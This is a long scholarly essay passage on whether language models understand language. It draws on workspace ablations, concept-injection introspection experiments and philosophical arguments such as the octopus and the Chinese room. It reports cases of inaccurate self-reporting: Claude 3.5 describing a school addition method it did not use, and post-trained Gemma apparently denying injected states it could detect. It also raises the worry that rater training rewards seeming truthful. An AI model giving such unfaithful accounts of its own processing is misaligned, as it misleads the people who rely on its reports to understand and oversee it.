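Saying that the tasks need no understanding has awkward consequences. Teachers use multiple-choice questions to find out whether pupils have understood a subject, and they test reading by asking pupils to find an answer in a passage. It would also follow that most of what Claude writes involves no understanding, because removing the J-space changed the predicted next word in ordinary text much less often than it changed answers to two-step questions. The parrot claim would then be right about most of the model's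 output and wrong about a minority of it, which some people might accept.

But they would need an independent way to tell which tasks require understanding. Gurnee and colleagues call the tasks that a model can still do without the J-space "automatic", and suggest that this independence from the J-space could define the word for language models. They also say they cannot predict whether a given task will use the J-space. If "automatic" means only that a model can still do the task after the J-space is removed, then it is true by definition that models can do automatic tasks without it.

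If understanding instead does not need broadcast, the argument from the altered model is weaker. If that model still understands, it is not an example of fluent imitation, and the experiment has separated quick from deliberate understanding. The J-space would also no longer be a mark of understanding. Othello-GPT's record of the board, which that model uses for only one purpose, might be enough for understanding.

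Human reading involves a similar mixture. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, people who see the word "dog" without being aware of it recognise "puppy" more easily a few seconds later. Baars holds that compounds such as "potato soup" have no such effect, because combining the two meanings requires the workspace. If he is right, readers process the meanings of single words automatically but need broadcast to combine them.

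Skilled readers can also read aloud well without paying attention. A father may read a bedtime story with the right intonation while planning the next day's shopping, then reach the bottom of the page with no idea what happened. He has not taken in the page, but it would be odd to say that he doesn't understand English. People credit him with understanding because he could have followed the story, answered the child's questions or changed the ending if he had needed to.

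This suggests that understanding requires the ability to broadcast a piece of information, even if much of its use is automatic. Claude can sometimes broadcast information on demand. When it wraps text, it tracks the length of a line without any numbers appearing in the J-space. When someone asks for the length, the number appears there and the answer depends on it.

In one experiment, Claude read a passage that mentioned croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. Researchers asked it to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. When they removed "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space, Claude could still name France when asked for the implied country, but it became about five times as likely to say France when asked for a different one. The information was still somewhere in the model and could produce the habitual response, but Claude could no longer reliably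 use it to avoid that response.

The view that understanding requires an ability also has a drawback. If the intact model and the altered one wrote the same Spanish sentence by the same process, only the intact model would count as understanding it. People already accept something similar about the father and a screen reader that speaks the same page aloud, so this seems easier to accept than the drawbacks of the other two answers.

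Even internal broadcast may not be strictly necessary. Without the J-space, Claude's performance on mathematical word problems dropped much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues think the written text took the place of the workspace, much as paper does for a person who cannot do long division mentally. If so, a system could use information flexibly with very little internal broadcast, as long as it could read what it had written.

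### Understanding and experience

None of these arguments depends on whether Claude feels anything. Masley defends separating understanding from feeling by pointing out that people say a forklift "lifts" things, although once only people and some animals did. He thinks avoiding human terms for abilities a machine has is as misleading as using them for abilities it lacks. The comparison works if understanding, like lifting, consists in what a system can do. Someone who thinks understanding is the conscious grasp of a meaning would say the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

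Masley also does not claim that shared information is enough by itself. His first essay argues that current models can reproduce whatever access to information human thinking needs. He leaves the further claim, that they have everything necessary and sufficient for understanding, for a second essay. He says many people use "thinking" mainly to mean carrying a line of reasoning through to a new case. Hearsay-II's blackboard and the link between "violin" and "river" do not meet that standard, whether or not they involve experience.

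People who accept the same findings about Claude's workspace disagree widely about experience. Dehaene and Naccache hold that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace, and that nothing further needs explaining. They expect some critics to use Claude as a counterexample to their theory, arguing that it has a workspace but is obviously not conscious. Butlin and colleagues think the results should make phenomenal consciousness in language models modestly more likely, but they remain highly uncertain.

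One reason to doubt that a workspace is enough for consciousness is that researchers developed workspace theory to explain why some human mental states are conscious and others are not. Both kinds of state occur in a living brain that controls a body, so researchers could explain the difference without mentioning these shared conditions. If some of them are necessary for consciousness, a machine could have a workspace without being conscious.

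The same reasoning applies to understanding. In people, the workspace marks the difference between using a concept flexibly and using it automatically, but the person has the concept either way. A theory of that difference assumes the concept is already there, so it gives no reason to think that adding a workspace to a program without concepts would produce understanding. This conclusion fits the intuition about Hearsay-II.

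### A study that could separate the explanations

Signs of a workspace might indicate that a model has learned something general, or only that it can access stored facts efficiently. Keyon Vafa, who worked on the taxi study, treats understanding as having a consistent world model. In Harvard University's *Does AI understand?* (2025), he says researchers need ways to measure the quality of world models. Applying workspace measures to language models whose way of answering is already known would be a useful check on those measures.

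Suppose researchers invent 300 countries and give each one a climate, which determines its main crop, usual clothing and roof shape. They train one group of small language models on text about these countries, and a second group on the same text with the crops, clothes and roofs shuffled among the countries so that no rule connects them. They continue training until every model correctly answers all the questions it has practised. An examiner who asked only those questions could not tell the groups apart.

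The researchers also leave some facts out of the training text, such as roof shapes in a third of the countries. Models that have learned how climate affects buildings should get these right, while models that have only memorised facts must guess. The researchers use these answers, rather than any internal measurement, to decide which models count as generalising. A model in the first group may also turn out to have memorised everything. Nanda's network for adding modulo 113 memorised early in training and generalised only later. Saved copies of one network from before and after such a change would therefore give an even closer comparison.

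Other researchers then look for a workspace without knowing which models are which. They set their predictions and the threshold for a pass before they look.

| Measurement | If a workspace indicates general knowledge | If it indicates access to stored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Amplification and relay of shared directions | Stronger in generalising models | Similar in both kinds |
| Swapping one country for another | Changes several answers correctly mainly in generalising models | Works about equally well in both kinds |
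| Removing the shared directions | Harms generalising models more, especially on new questions | Harms both kinds about equally on practised questions |

The country names would have to be single tokens, because the J-lens has no vectors for longer names. As a control, a random network should go through the same tests.

The study would also measure how often imitators pass an internal test, a rate we can now only guess. Suppose 16 of 20 generalising models pass, and 4 of 20 memorising models do. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so a pass raises a 50% probability that a model generalises to 80%. If 15 of the 20 memorising models pass instead, the ratio is 0.8/0.75 ≈ 1.07, and a pass raises the probability only to 52%. The real figures would show how much weight to give a sign of broadcast.

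Dehaene and Naccache propose a further test, drawn from human experiments, that uses sequences such as AAAAB. After four As, the most recent items suggest another A, but someone who has learned the whole pattern expects a B. People's brains respond to the local regularity even in sleep and coma, but detecting the whole pattern depends on consciousness. If the J-space plays a similar role in Claude, removing it should impair predictions based on the whole pattern but not those based on the most recent items. A model could still memorise the pattern AAAAB, so this would test the analogy with the human workspace better than it would test understanding.

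The main practical difficulty is model size. Gurnee and colleagues found a workspace even in a model that had not gone through post-training, but they do not know how early in training it appears or whether small models have one. If neither group of small models showed signs of a workspace, researchers would learn nothing about memorising. They could instead teach the invented facts to a large open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 27B and compare the facts it can only have memorised with those it can work out. But that model would already have general abilities from its earlier training, so researchers could not use it to see what a system that only memorises looks like inside.

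## Whether a model's reports about itself reflect its internal states

A model's claim that it understands something is weak evidence that it does, though asking is much quicker than searching the model for a workspace. "I understand" is a common sentence in the text that models learn from, and a system that only predicts text would write it wherever a person would. If understanders and imitators are about equally likely to make the claim, the likelihood ratio is close to one. A denial is also weak evidence, because developers reward particular ways of talking about the assistant in post-training. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, says that training text gives models a "playbook" for acting like introspective agents, whether or not they are. Researchers can check a report by changing the internal state it describes and seeing whether the report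 changes too.

### A false account of addition

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with the last digit. When they asked the model how it had reached 95, it instead described the method taught in schools, saying it had added the ones, carried the one and added the tens.

The model probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add because correct sums lowered the training penalty. Training did not require its explanations to match the method it uses to add.

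The mistake isn't good evidence that the model fails to understand addition. People often invent explanations of their own behaviour, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977. Someone might do the sum by rounding 59 up to 60 and then describe the school method out of habit. But the example shows that a model can give a correct answer along with a plausible but false account of how it got there.

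### Four conditions for introspection

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective if it meets four conditions:

1. Accuracy: the description is true. Claude's account of addition fails here.
2. Grounding: the description depends causally on the state it describes. A model may correctly call itself a transformer only because developers trained it to, without examining anything.
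3. Internality: this dependence does not run through the model's own earlier output. A model that has mentioned bread in every sentence could work out its preoccupation by rereading them.
4. Metacognitive representation: the model represents the fact that it is in the state before describing it. Suppose researchers stimulate a tendency to say "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about" as anyone would, and only then give in to the tendency.

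Lindsey's experiments test the first three conditions and provide at most indirect evidence for the fourth.

### Injecting a thought

To obtain a vector for a concept such as bread, Lindsey recorded a model's activation just before it answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activation for other words. He then added a multiple of this vector *v* to the residual stream:

*h′* = *h* + α*v*

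In one test, the model was told that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into its mind, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect anything.

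The true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3%, since a rate of 3% would produce none in 100 trials about 5% of the time. Even so, a correct report from Opus 4.1 is good evidence of an injection, with a likelihood ratio of at least 0.20/0.03, or about 7. The absence of a report is only weak evidence against an injection, lowering a 50% probability to about 44%.

In the successful trials, Opus 4.1 said it had detected something and only then wrote the injected word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own text. Lindsey warns that the model may have made up the rest of its description, such as a remark that the thought felt "overly intense".

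In another experiment, the researchers wrote Claude's reply for it, using a random word such as "bread", then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. When the researchers had added the vector for "bread" to its activations before the reply, Claude more often said the word was intentional and invented a reason for it. Adding the vector after the reply had no similar effect. Claude's answer therefore seems to depend partly on a record of what it was about to say, and researchers can make the answer false by altering that record.

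### The part of a concept that drives the report

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues split each concept vector into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part typically accounted for 6–7% of the vector's variance. They scaled the two parts to equal strength and injected each into Claude Sonnet 4.5 while it processed the user's message.

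The J-space part made Claude report the concept nearly as often as a J-lens vector did, but the remainder produced few reports even at several times the strength. The remainder's effect almost disappeared when the researchers prevented it from changing the relevant J-space directions in later layers. They got a similar result when they asked Claude to think of an item in a category and name it. Swapping the J-space parts of two concepts put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

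The reports also depended on the attention heads that relay J-space content between positions. Without these heads, the rate at which Claude reported an injected concept fell from 0.54 to 0.09. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not reduce the rate.

The J-lens finds directions that dispose a model to say particular words, so injecting one predictably makes that word more likely. But the injected word "lightning" became likely only at the point in Claude's reply where it had to name its thought. This suggests that Claude retrieved the concept when it needed it to answer the question.

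However, Gurnee and colleagues wrote the start of Claude's reply, which claimed that it had detected a thought, so their experiment is better evidence about how Claude names a concept than about how it notices an injection. Without an injection, Claude would most likely have named "elephant". The J-lens had also found that word while Claude was reading the question, so even a false report of an injection may depend on something inside the model.

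### Descriptions of experience

Gurnee and colleagues also asked Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness while they removed the strongest J-lens directions in roughly the first third of the middle band of layers. Claude still wrote fluently about its own processing, but its descriptions became flat and mechanical. Another language model scored how often the responses used experiential language, and the scores fell sharply for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Disturbances of the same size in other directions barely changed the scores.

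Before the removal, "thinking" was among the top ten J-lens words at 58% of the positions and layers checked, "feeling" at 17% and "conscious" at 7%. One possible interpretation is that Claude normally examines its experiences and that the removal stopped it from doing so.

But the same thing happened when Claude described other people. When asked to imagine someone opening a letter from a person they hadn't heard from in years, the altered model wrote something closer to a log of events. Claude can't observe an imaginary person's experience, so its usual description must come from general knowledge of how people feel and how writers describe it. The simplest explanation is that the removed directions help Claude write about any mind, including its own. Removing them also made experiential language less common in fiction, though the quality of the stories fell only slightly.

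Someone who thinks Claude has self-knowledge could reply that people imagine others' feelings by drawing on their own, so damaging Claude's self-knowledge would also make it worse at describing other people's feelings. That is possible, but then we can't use the experiment to distinguish self-knowledge from a general ability to write about experience. Better evidence of self-knowledge would be a set of directions whose removal made Claude worse at describing its own states but not other people's.

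### A bias towards saying yes

An injection might make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and the model did not answer yes more often. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) uses the same kind of control, with questions such as whether the Earth is flat. Lindsey also considered whether Claude claims to detect a thought because that gives it a chance to mention the injected word. He told it to talk about any concept it liked if it detected nothing, and it still reported injections in 18% of 50 trials.

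In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with stricter controls. Among coherent replies, Qwen detected between 3.6% and 53.9% of injections, depending on the layer. It raised no false alarms, but only 30 trials had no injection.

They then asked questions that resembled the original more closely. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as that it had received one itself. Even at a layer and strength where it did better on that test, in 29% of trials it claimed to feel that it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers, Qwen answered yes to the original question more often than to any of these, so a bias toward yes explains some of its reports but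 probably not all of them.

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, looked for a bias toward saying yes inside Google's Gemma 3 27B. If a single direction in the activations made the model say yes, then for any concepts A and B, the vectors A − B and B − A would push the model opposite ways along it, so at most one could trigger a report. Among pairs of concepts that the model usually detected, both vectors triggered a report 23.3% of the time. A single direction therefore could not be the whole mechanism, though one did explain much of the difference between detected and undetected concepts.

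Training also strongly affects how readily a model claims to detect something. Macar and colleagues compared three versions of Gemma, including one from which they had removed a direction involved in refusing requests.

| Version of Gemma | Reports after an injection | Reports without one |
|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| After post-training, without the refusal direction | 63.8% | 7.3% |

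The first version's claims are uninformative because it makes them equally often in both conditions. The second rarely reports an injection, but the third row suggests it could detect many that it doesn't report. Macar and colleagues think models learn to deny having thoughts when they learn to refuse requests. This is a good reason not to accept a model's denial of an inner state without other evidence.

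### A detector of unusual activations

A model could also detect that its activations are abnormal without identifying what they represent. Lindsey suggested this mechanism himself, and Macar and colleagues found a circuit in Gemma that works roughly like this. Some features respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress other features that normally make the model answer "no". Components in later layers, mostly separate from those that detect the disturbance, then name the concept.

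The wrong guesses in Lederman and Mahowald's study fit this explanation. When Qwen detected an injection but named the wrong concept, its guess was "apple" 74.8% of the time. If it had partly recognised the content, its guesses should have been related to the injected word. Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the reply, while correct ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald think the continuing injection gradually pushed the model towards the right word. When they stopped injecting at the end of the prompt, Qwen detected almost as many injections, but at later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often.

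Claude may have better access to the content, since Gurnee and colleagues injected concepts only into the user's message and Claude still named most of them. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, 2026) also found that information about a concept can persist after the injection ends. Lederman and Mahowald object that a lasting effect on which word the model favours does not show that the model recognised an injected thought.

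Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested the detector explanation with a condition they call "gaslight". The prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept, but the researchers did not change its activations. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B detected real injections in the standard test but also classified many gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added "textual manipulation" as a third possible answer, the models still could not reliably distinguish it from injection.

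This is evidence against the claim that these models detect tampering with their activations in particular, but weaker evidence against introspection in general. A prompt about an obsession changes what a model represents, and a person can notice an intrusive thought without knowing where it came from. Singh and colleagues accept that a system could monitor its states without knowing their source. They also note that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeded a certain size. The report would be accurate and depend on the internal state, but few people would call the rule self-aware.

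The controlled experiments provide good evidence that some reports of injections depend on the model's internal state and not only on its text. They do not show that the models represent their own states as states, which was Lindsey's fourth condition.

### Accurate reports with the wrong cause

Injections are artificial, and a model might use different cues to report its normal states. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to report the activation of one of their own neurons at a given word. The reports were accurate on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's activation with a different value, most reports did not change to match, especially for neurons in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activation from other information that usually went with it,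 which the researchers call causal bypass.

Singh and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier study that asked models to predict labels based on their own activations. Simple classifiers given only the vectors for the input words did as well as the models, so the task did not require access to later activations.

Tang and colleagues largely solved the problem by also training the model on trials in which the neuron's value had been replaced and only a report of the new value counted as correct. This made the reports change with the neuron's value and improved their accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The ability did not extend to neurons or layers left out of training, so a model that reports one internal state reliably may still report others unreliably.

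None of these experiments tested the statement "I understand". Researchers could test it by asking Claude whether it can answer a two-step question, then asking again with the J-space suppressed, which nearly eliminates its ability to answer such questions. If Claude still claimed it could answer, its claim would not depend on the ability. If the claims became rarer, researchers would need to check whether they also became rarer for grammar questions, which Claude can still answer without the J-space.

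## Meaning, reference and the objection that internal evidence cannot reach them

A model could describe its internal states accurately and still mean nothing by its words. Bender and her co-authors base much of the parrot claim on an argument about meaning that doesn't depend on how any particular model works. If they are right, researchers could explain every activation in a text-only model without showing that its word "ice" refers to ice.

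### The argument from form

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, bytes in a file or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation *M* that pairs each expression *e* with the communicative intents *i* it can evoke, and understanding as recovering *i* from *e*.

A second relation, *C*, pairs the expression *e* with its conventional meaning *s*, which stays the same in every use. If Mia's brother says "Your ice is melting", the conventional meaning is that her ice is turning to water, but he may intend her to put it in the freezer. Mia works out his intent from the conventional meaning and what she knows about him. Conventional meanings also connect language to something outside it, because they need a means of interpretation, such as testing them for truth against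 a model of the world.

The argument runs as follows:

1. Meaning is a relation between linguistic form and something outside language.
2. A language model's training data contain only form.
3. Form alone does not carry enough information to learn the relation.
4. So a language model cannot learn meaning.

Here "language model" covers only systems that developers train purely to predict strings of text.

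### The octopus

Two English speakers, A and B, are alone on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

O does well at small talk. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one and asks how it went. O cannot build the catapult because it does not know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because it has noticed that similar messages about mangoes and nails often got that reply. A may be satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself.

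Finally, an angry bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say O would fail the test at this point, except that the bear eats A before she notices the deception. They put a similar question to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

### Testing the premises

The prediction about O's replies has held up poorly. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that language models often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. Bender and Koller thought O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies to keep up the pretence, because people always have new things to talk about. But a system can handle new messages by using regularities, as any chatbot of feasible size has to.

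They also say that O could not pick out a coconut from a set of objects. This is true, but someone who has only read about quinces might be unable to pick one out from other fruit, and most people would still say that the word "quince" means something to her.

The third premise is a claim about how much information text contains. To support it, Bender and Koller imagine a model that trains on all the Java code on GitHub, without seeing a program run, and then has to execute one. They define the meaning of a Java program as the function from its inputs to its outputs, and they argue that code alone does not reveal this function. Colleagues objected that GitHub also contains unit tests, which pair inputs with their correct outputs. Bender and Koller accepted that a model could conceivably learn from these, but only if a developer equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This reply is weak,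 because a model lowers its training penalty by predicting the expected output in a unit test, even if nobody has told it what a test is.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, suggest that text is like a low-dimensional projection of human thought. They compare text to measurements of the moon's movement, which people can use to build a theory of gravity because gravity caused the movement. They also cite a 1980 result that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a high-dimensional system from a series of measurements of one dimension. These analogies do not prove that text reveals meaning, but they make that possibility much harder to rule out in advance.

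Bender and Koller also considered whether a network's internal representations could be meanings. They answered that the representations capture similarity between words but are not conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations. Nor, they argued, are the representations communicative intents, because they would not enable anyone to build the catapult. Later findings somewhat challenge this answer. Othello-GPT's record of the board determines which moves it treats as legal, so the network tests strings against a model of something. But the first premise still requires that model to be connected to something outside the system.

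### The Chinese room

In the Chinese Room thought experiment, the philosopher John Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing. He knows no Chinese. People outside the room call one batch a story and another a set of questions, and they give him rules in English for handing back symbols in response. He recognises the symbols only by their shapes. His answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he does not understand a word of the story.

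Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding. He "can have any formal program you like" and still not understand Chinese, so on his view a better program would make no difference. But Block's list-searching machine was unintelligent because its processing was so crude, which gives researchers a reason to check whether a real system does something better.

According to the *systems reply*, Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise all the rules and do the work in his head. In that case, he said, "there isn't anything in the system that isn't in him" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*). He also thought the reply would imply that minds are everywhere, since someone could describe a stomach as processing information.

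The answer about memorising the rules is not decisive, because a system inside a person might have abilities that the person cannot use. If a friend asked Searle in English what happened in the story, he could not say, although he had just answered the same question in Chinese. He cannot use the information when he speaks English or decides what to do. If understanding is flexible use, this explains why Searle does not understand the story. It does not show whether the system that answers in Chinese understands it, since that system might share the information widely among its own processes.

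The *robot reply* proposes connecting the computer to a camera and mechanical limbs, so that its symbols have causes and effects in the world. Searle responded that the camera would only give him more symbols, and that he would not know where they came from.

His response also applies to symbols inside a model. Suppose the room has a notice board. When a story is about France, the rules tell Searle to pin up a certain symbol, and the rules for answering questions about capitals, currencies and continents all depend on it. If someone replaces it with the symbol for China, his answers change to ones that are correct for China, much as Claude's often did when researchers swapped concepts in the J-space. Searle still does not know what either symbol means. He could therefore accept all of Anthropic's findings about broadcast and still deny that they are evidence of understanding.

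The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's broader target as functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states, whatever physical parts play those roles. Searle rejects functionalism, so he needs to explain what brains add to signal processing and why a machine could not have it, since neurons do not know what their signals mean.

### Meaning from relations among concepts

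Piantadosi and Hill reject the first premise of the argument from form. Many meaningful words, such as "justice", have no obvious referent, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although none exists. Reference is not enough to explain meaning even for words that name ordinary objects. A country could have microscopic or clear glass postage stamps, and people would still recognise them as stamps because someone pays for them and attaches them to letters to get the letters delivered.

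In conceptual role theory, a word's meaning comes mainly from its relations to other concepts. Most people cannot say what force or mass ultimately is, but they can understand *F* = *ma* as a relation between force, mass and acceleration. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, important for some words and irrelevant to others. They conclude that researchers cannot tell what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, and must examine how its internal states relate to one another.

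This makes internal evidence more important than any other kind, and some of it is favourable. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe experiments in which Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick drew small worlds out of text characters and gave GPT-3 a few examples of directions such as "left" and "north". The model could then use related directions it had not been shown, even after the researchers rotated the world. Smaller models could not do this. Other researchers compared 12 language models trained only on text with 14 vision models trained only on images, and found that linear maps could align their representations.

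The main problem with this view is that the same relations can fit more than one set of things. A system that knew only that north is opposite south, and that both are at right angles to east and west, could swap "north" and "south" without contradicting anything it knew. Text contains many more relations, which rule out most such swaps. But Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that something beyond the relations must explain why one network of concepts, rather than another equally coherent one, applies to our world. They also say that structural matches are too easy to find to establish reference on their own. Researchers met the same problem when a flexible enough mapping fitted an algorithm to random networks.

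### Reference through other speakers

Suppose some ants by chance leave a trail that looks like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a student called Luke texts the same sentence to a friend. Gödel proved this, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. In Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, which made the same mistake. His only substantive belief about Peano is therefore false and describes Gödel better, but his word "Peano" still refers to Peano.

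This supports *externalism*, the view that a word's reference depends on things outside the speaker's mind. Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano. People who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still refer to elms by relying on experts. Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to the second premise of the argument from form. The strings in a model's training data have histories that connect them to people and trees, and these histories may fix what the words refer to even if the model has no access to them.

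This is a different claim from the one Bender and Koller attack. They ask whether a model can learn how words relate to the world, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the model's words refer to things in the world. A model's words could refer even if the model had not learned that relation, just as a photocopied letter about Peano refers to him although the photocopier has learned nothing.

Whether the photocopier is a fair comparison depends on whether a model belongs to the community of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen leave this open, but they describe Izzy, a person who grows up in a sensory deprivation chamber and learns language entirely through a screen. They expect most people would say that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example is good evidence that reference does not require sensory contact with the thing referred to. It is weaker evidence about language models, because Izzy is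 human, and when he writes "Get me out of here!" we assume that he wants to get out.

If externalism is right, internal evidence cannot settle what a word refers to. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever write of reference in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) that "looking at internal computation structure is just wrong-headed through and through". But on this view a speaker can refer to Peano without understanding anything about his work, so showing that a model's words refer would leave most of the dispute about understanding unresolved.

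### Content from causes and training

Coelho Mollo and Millière give internal states a larger role in their account. Their *vector grounding problem* is how a model's vectors could be about anything if they connect only to other vectors. They set aside four things that researchers also call grounding: links to sensory representations, links between words, shared understanding between speakers, and links to a database. Each of these connects one representation to another, so something else must still connect the representations to the world.

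They take two conditions from philosophical theories of representation:

- **Information:** as Harding also requires, the state carries information that the system uses. Here the information must come from a causal connection to something in the world.
- **Function:** through learning or selection, the state has acquired the job of carrying that information. It can then misrepresent, by failing at its job.

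Text-only models can meet the information condition indirectly, because the people who wrote their training text had contact with the world. Similarly, most people know about enriched uranium only from others, but their thoughts are still about it.

The function condition is harder to meet. A model trained to predict the next token succeeds when it matches the text, even if the text is false. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that reinforcement learning from human feedback meets the condition. Raters are told to prefer truthful answers, so the training gives the model the function of producing statements that match the world.

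But a rater who does not know whether an answer is true can reward only what seems true, so the model may have acquired the function of satisfying raters. Rewarding code for passing its tests avoids this problem, because the reward depends on how the program behaves.

If content depends on history, an exact copy of Claude's weights produced by accident would write the same sentences as Claude, but its states would have no content. People who agree with Block that a machine's origin makes no difference to its intelligence may find this hard to accept.

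Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that grounded states amount to understanding. Some neurons represent edges in a visual scene without understanding anything about edges. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. One answer is that it removes the objection that a model's states are meaningless tokens. If Claude's state for France is about France, Searle's opponents no longer have to answer that objection, but they still have to show that Claude uses the state with understanding.

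Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, rejects this whole approach. He describes grounding as something organisms achieve through a "concern-laden encounter with the world", and holds that language coordinates with this encounter but does not create it. A model that is not an organism would therefore lack grounding, no matter how its states carried information. The view captures the fact that melting ice matters to someone with a warm drink. But its defenders need to show that such concern is necessary for meaning, not just for caring about what one means.

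### Images, tools and action

Most of today's leading models learn from images as well as text, and many can search the web, run programs and operate a computer. Coelho Mollo and Millière note in their blog post *The Vector Grounding Problem* that language models are increasingly multimodal and increasingly part of systems that use tools.

Bender and Koller wrote in 2020 that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They mentioned photos, records of whether a dialogue succeeded, and eye movements, and called this an exciting direction for research. In one of their thought experiments, a model is given English text and a separate set of photos, then asked, "How many dogs in the picture are jumping?" They thought it would fail because nothing had connected the words to the photos. Models that train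 on images paired with text have that connection, so the argument from form does not apply to them as it stands.

Training that rewards working code goes further, because the rewards come from running programs on inputs and checking the outputs. Under Bender and Koller's definition of meaning for Java, this training supplies the information about meaning that their imaginary model lacked.

Bender still told El País in 2026 that language models manipulate only form. That claim is easier to reconcile with the 2020 paper if what models lack is communicative intent. A captioned photo shows a dog but not why someone wrote the caption. Bender and Koller also cite studies of how children learn language. Babies from English-speaking homes learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart when a person interacted with them in Mandarin, but not when they watched Mandarin television. Toddlers learned a new word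 from someone who was attending to the same object, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These studies show how important interaction is for children, but a machine might learn in some other way.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. They imagine an implant called a sensorigraph that records everything millions of people perceive and do from birth, and a model trained to predict the next few seconds of the recordings. The model would learn how the word "ice" relates to cold, wetness and the movement of a hand, and its data would contain much more information about the world than text does. But it would still be learning from records of people's contact with the world rather than from its own.

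They apply the same reasoning to real systems. They say that CLIP, an early model that learned to match images with captions, fails their function condition because nothing in its training gives it the function of describing the world correctly. This is hard to accept, since a caption about a jumping dog is wrong for a photo of a sleeping cat, and a rater's opinion seems no closer to the world than the photo is. They are more convincing about SayCan, which uses a language model to break a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. Developers did not train the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so the robot's actions could not change what the model's states were about.

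Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast SayCan with a program in a simulated room. The program looked at an unfamiliar object, received the text "This is a dax", and later had to pick up a dax. Its success or failure shaped its training. They have little doubt that its word "dax" referred to the virtual object. By this standard, giving a web browser to a model that has already been trained does less to make its words refer to things than training it on the results of its own actions.

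On Searle's view, a model would not gain understanding from images, search results or error messages, because they all reach it as more symbols. Salvaggio makes a similar point about a model that reads a train timetable.

### Communicative intention

A system's words might refer to ice without the system intending to tell anyone about ice. Bender and Koller do not clearly separate reference from communicative intent, because they define meaning as a relation to that intent. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something they do not mean. The doctor's words still have a meaning, though the doctor did not intend to convey it.

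*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), by contrast, treats intentions as necessary for meaning. In reply to the example of Luke, it argues that someone can intend to refer to Peano without knowing anything about him, so Luke's ignorance doesn't show that intention is unnecessary. The ants may fail to refer because they intend nothing.

Mandelkern and Linzen distinguish a thick intention from a thin one. With a thick intention, Luke would use the name "Peano" for whoever best fits his beliefs about Peano, which would wrongly make him refer to Gödel. With a thin intention, he means to use the name for whoever his community uses it for. This intention can be implicit, as it must be in young children, who use names successfully but cannot explain what a speech community is. Mandelkern and Linzen do not decide whether language models have such intentions, but warn against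 holding models to a higher standard than children.

Piantadosi and Hill divide intention differently. Words have semantic intent if they come from an internal representation of what they mean, and pragmatic intent if the system produces them to achieve something. They think large models probably have some of both, since these models appear to plan in a limited way.

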